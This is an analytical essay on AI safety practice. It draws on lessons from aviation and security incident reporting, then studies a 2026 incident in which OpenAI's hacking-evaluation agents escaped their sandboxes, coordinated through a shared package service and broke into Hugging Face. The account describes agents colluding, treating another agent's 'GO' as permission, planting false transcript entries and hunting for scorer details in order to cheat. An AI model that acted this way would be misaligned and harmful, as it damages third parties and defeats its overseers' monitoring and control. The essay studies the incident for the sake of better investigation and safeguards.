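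Anthropic's policy suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible if a pause by one careful company would only leave the field to careless ones. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

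Competition is compatible with safety when every company has to meet the same standard. Airlines compete on price and still fly safely, because none of them is allowed to save money by skipping inspections. Victor thinks the concentration of the AI industry helps, since a few companies could cover most of the frontier market and two countries dominate it. Those companies would still need some assurance about Chinese developers, or the argument about the sixth company would apply to them.

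The carriers also offer a partial answer to the separate problem of speed. Their crews work very fast, but they follow well-practised routines, and anyone can stop the work. An AI company could similarly release products quickly after changes it understands, and keep a slower procedure for models with new abilities. Someone would need the authority to decide which procedure applies, without losing a bonus if the slower one delays a launch.

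Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry down and called his concerns a "distraction". He said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies could face for rogue agents. Liability could change what managers do, because it makes the company pay for more of the harm. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, or for a danger that managers have stopped noticing. The managers who launched Challenger, for example, did not expect an accident, so they did not expect to be held liable for one.

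## Learning from accidents and near misses

Managers who have stopped noticing a danger may recognise it again if they learn how often their company has narrowly avoided an accident. Aviation and information security both have established ways of passing on such lessons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, which gave AI developers an accident to learn from.

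### How aviation learns

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses in the United States since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but asked NASA to run it, because the FAA can fine pilots and NASA can't. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and publishes what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty,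 unless it involved a crime or an accident. Aviation settles the conflict between elspood and Dobbe over blame by protecting people who admit errors but not those who admit deliberate violations.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the US. It can't make rules or punish anyone, and it has been fully independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975, so it has little reason to protect the FAA from criticism. Its investigators can take possession of the wreckage and flight recorders and compel witnesses to testify. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis. The board publishes its findings, and courts can't use its conclusions in claims for damages.

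Aviation investigators also look for causes beyond the pilots' actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a widely used scheme that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices.

All this depends on people trusting NASA enough to report their mistakes and on investigators not needing a company's permission. Aircraft designs also change slowly, so the lessons from one crew's near miss remain useful to others. AI models change much faster, though a new model may well share its predecessor's faults.

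### How information security learns

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, rather than selling the flaw to criminals or publishing it at once. The finder publishes the details later, when the maker has had time to fix the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, some makers would never fix the flaws reported to them. The finder also needs a contact at the company and a promise that it won't sue.

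A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. A company that offers one has to define what counts as a flaw and be able to fix the flaws people report. Both are harder with an AI model. Developers can't correct a harmful answer by editing a line of code, and a trick that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, so the finder may have to warn several companies at once.

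After an outage or a security breach, many technology companies write a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. A good one needs complete logs and managers who don't punish people for describing their own mistakes. But the company usually decides whether to publish it and what to leave out.

These practices took a long time to spread. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, copied itself onto about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A loose network of researchers and system administrators stopped it, partly because some of them happened to have each other's phone numbers. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recounts how this led to the founding of CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network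 of such teams took some 15 years. The main difficulty was getting people in different companies and countries to trust each other.

### Asking why an action made sense

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) sets out her method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Analysts collect the facts and draw the control structure as it stood when the accident happened. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

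Asking why an action made sense at the time protects analysts against hindsight bias. After an accident, it is obvious which alarm mattered, but during the event it was one of many. An analyst who concludes that somebody was careless has usually stopped too early, because the next person in the same job will face the same conditions.

In the overnight deletion, for example, the engineer responsible for checking the agent's changes knew of 400 test accounts, all safe to delete, so approving the change made sense. Disciplining the engineer would achieve nothing, but a warning that another team is changing the same accounts might prevent the next loss.

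### The summer of 2026 at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the public evidence about the attack on it comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

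OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computer closed off from the internet and the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package service, which could reach the internet.

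The trouble had begun in May, when OpenAI was training several research models, including the one that later carried out most of the attack. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
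|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Investigated an alert and left the evaluation running |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it stopped working | Blocked the known route, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Escaped again, set up a new message board and found exposed passwords | Nothing in the published timeline |
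| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing in the published timeline |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

During the break-in, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, although no person had told them to.

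Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July. The next day the two companies compared findings and realised that they were investigating the same stolen passwords.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had already worked out the flags by another route. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. In Leveson's terms, they were acting on a wrong process model, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and would have accepted the flags they already had.

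### Why nobody stopped the agents earlier

The loss was the damage to Hugging Face, and the hazard was that agents with hacking skills could reach computers outside the test. Four groups of people had some control over this hazard.

| Controller | Responsible for | What it knew | Why its action may have made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that noticed the messages in May | Not published | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had forbidden internet access | Not published |
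| On-call responders, 27 June | Judging alerts | ExploitGym agents were probing the network and using the package service to communicate | Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things |
| Leaders of the response on 5 July | Containing the compromise | Agents had taken control of one service | They had closed the route the agents used |
| Hugging Face's security staff | Protecting their own platform | An unknown attacker was inside | They had no reason to suspect a test at OpenAI |

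The last column is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has published what its staff decided on 27 June but not why. The advice to leave the evaluation running looks baffling now, but the responders had by then traced a suspicious scan to a test of hacking ability, which may have seemed a sufficient explanation. To see the danger, they would have needed to know which computers the test allowed the agents to attack.

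The leaders of the July response apparently saw the problem as a flaw in one service, and their actions were sensible on that view. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the agents had been trying every route they could find, and on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, they got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had removed the cause of one incident and carried on, much as the Air Force did in its "fly-fix-fly" days.

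The agents were able to cooperate because OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same login to the package service, so agents in separate sandboxes could read what others had written there. The company removed this login in July, but the rebuilt service still let agents leave text where others could find it. This goes against one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, which is to minimise what different users have in common. The shared service also kept material from one test to the next. On 19 July another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

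The responders also lacked feedback about what the agents were trying to do. They received alerts about a network scan, an outage and unusual account activity, all of which can have innocent causes. The agents' written reasoning was much more explicit about their aims. OpenAI monitored such reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

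Knowledge within OpenAI was split between groups. One team saw messages between agents in May, and the June responders learned of the message board. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board. The company says such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Staff probably see an odd message between agents as a question for alignment researchers and a hijacked server as a job for the security team.

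OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and the company's shorter account says they "should have". Both phrases describe what people didn't do. They explain little about why people acted as they did, which is what a CAST analysis is meant to find out.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as one of the most severe. Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns, during which the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys.

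### Four readings of the incident

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the incident a normal accident in Perrow's sense. OpenAI's description of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" supports this reading. The company hadn't foreseen how impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents would combine. The foundation argues that society should almost welcome such accidents while they do little damage, because they reveal weaknesses before an enemy exploits them.

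But Perrow's theory also requires tight coupling, and here there was plenty of slack. Staff could have stopped the evaluation at any time in the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, with little consequence beyond a delay. Although the accident was hard to predict in May, it was much easier to prevent by July. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The Foundation for American Innovation also says the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk, but that talk, in August, only added details about the message board.

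In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He blames basic engineering lapses, such as weak monitoring of network traffic and action logs that the agents could alter. The best evidence for his view is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. When the models ran with the instructions and software that accompany them in OpenAI's products, their tendency to compromise computers outside the task fell more than 100-fold in some tests.

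The evidence about the records is less clear. OpenAI says the attempts at manipulation it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Both statements may be true if the logs accurately recorded a fake result. The false entries they found were small experiments, but they can't rule out that they missed more convincing ones. In either case, Haldar is right to propose an independent record that the agent can't write to, just as pilots can't edit a flight recorder.

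The incident was also a failure of alignment, since the models pursued success in ways their developers didn't intend. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a textbook example of such a failure. OpenAI's review of the training supports this. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly probed the computers around them and shared data with each other without permission, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and got full credit.

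The agents' reasoning during the attack is also hard to explain as an engineering lapse. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But some agents noted that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, so the models' training had not removed such limits altogether.

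Task difficulty also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. This supports both the systems reading, because OpenAI set tasks that nobody could complete, and the alignment reading, because an aligned agent would have reported that it was stuck.

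For security, OpenAI concluded that prevention, detection and response must each have several independent controls, and that staff should assume agents will find flaws nobody knows about. For alignment, it concluded that models need to learn to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

OpenAI also listed the value of its product safeguards under alignment. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that this confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The distinction matters for a company running many agents. Even if the safeguards had cut the number of attackers by a factor of 100, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and the main message board began with just one agent.

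In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) focuses more on who was harmed. He compares the incident to a chemical plant whose fumes drift over a town, because Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. His claim that the two companies had no relationship is an overstatement, since OpenAI was a customer, but buying a service doesn't give the buyer permission to attack it. The comparison explains little about the cause of the accident, but it does explain why OpenAI's view of an acceptable risk isn't enough, and why Mogull expects governments to step in if the industry can't show that it has its agents under control.

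The alignment reading best explains why the agents tried to get out, while the systems reading best explains why they succeeded and why it took so long to notice. Either a model that gave up on impossible tasks or a pause on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack, so there is little basis for calling it mainly an alignment problem or mainly a systems problem. A company choosing what to fix first can reasonably start with the systems, because checking that a test has no route to the internet is easier than checking what a model will do when it gets stuck.

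### What the investigators could not see

METR had called for independent investigations of serious incidents before it took part in this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR had already catalogued 44 incidents across four major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

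The investigation of the July attack fell well short of this. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, where they received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files and spoke with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had joined in the attack. The investigators warn that Sol made mistakes and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

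OpenAI also agreed the questions in advance. The period examined ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The training, the security measures and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. Everything publicly known about the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, which matter most for a CAST analysis, therefore comes from OpenAI.

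The terms also differed from the NTSB's in that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published study, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without telling readers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. An accident board that doesn't need an invitation doesn't face this pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to grant investigators the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, and legislators to compel companies that refuse.

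In 2025, Ezell and colleagues worked out what investigators of such incidents would need. Their framework sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, its tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues stress that this term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

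The framework fits much of the July attack. Training that rewarded cheating was a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared package service were contextual factors, and mistaking another agent's "GO" for permission was a cognitive error. The framework draws on aviation's four levels, but none of its three groups covers supervisors. An investigator who used it alone could explain the agents' behaviour in detail and miss the responders who left them running. CAST covers the responders but helps less with classifying an agent's mistakes, so investigators would do well to use both.

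Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence that developers should keep: complete logs of what goes into and out of each part of the system, a record of changes to the model, and details of the tools an agent used. Companies have privacy and cost reasons to delete logs. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept its users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its internal tests, it would have lost the first message of 12 May long before it discovered the attack 68 days later.

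Some evidence about the July attack is still missing or unpublished. Outside investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package service. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. If a routine timeout ended the worst of the attack, OpenAI was lucky, and others would benefit from knowing that.

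### What the law requires companies to report

Public databases don't fill these gaps, because they mostly rely on news articles and voluntary reports. Legislators have begun to require more.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
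| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

The EU also has reporting rules for AI in high-risk uses such as medical devices, but it has postponed most of its requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later.

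The July attack may not count under these definitions. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided that the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents did try to deceive a scorer, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could still dispute whether fooling a scorer subverts the developer's controls, and how much the risk of catastrophe increased. In Europe, the answer would depend on whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough and how the rules treat a research model that OpenAI never released.

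The earlier warnings almost certainly wouldn't count as reportable incidents. In May, agents had exchanged notes and reached the internet without harming anyone, and in June they had taken over a service that belonged to OpenAI. Another company running similar tests could have used these near misses to check its own package service before July. But reports under these laws go to authorities concerned with serious harm, and California can fine a developer that breaks its rules. None of the three laws creates an outside body like NASA's, to which an engineer could report in confidence that an agent had got out but had not yet caused harm.
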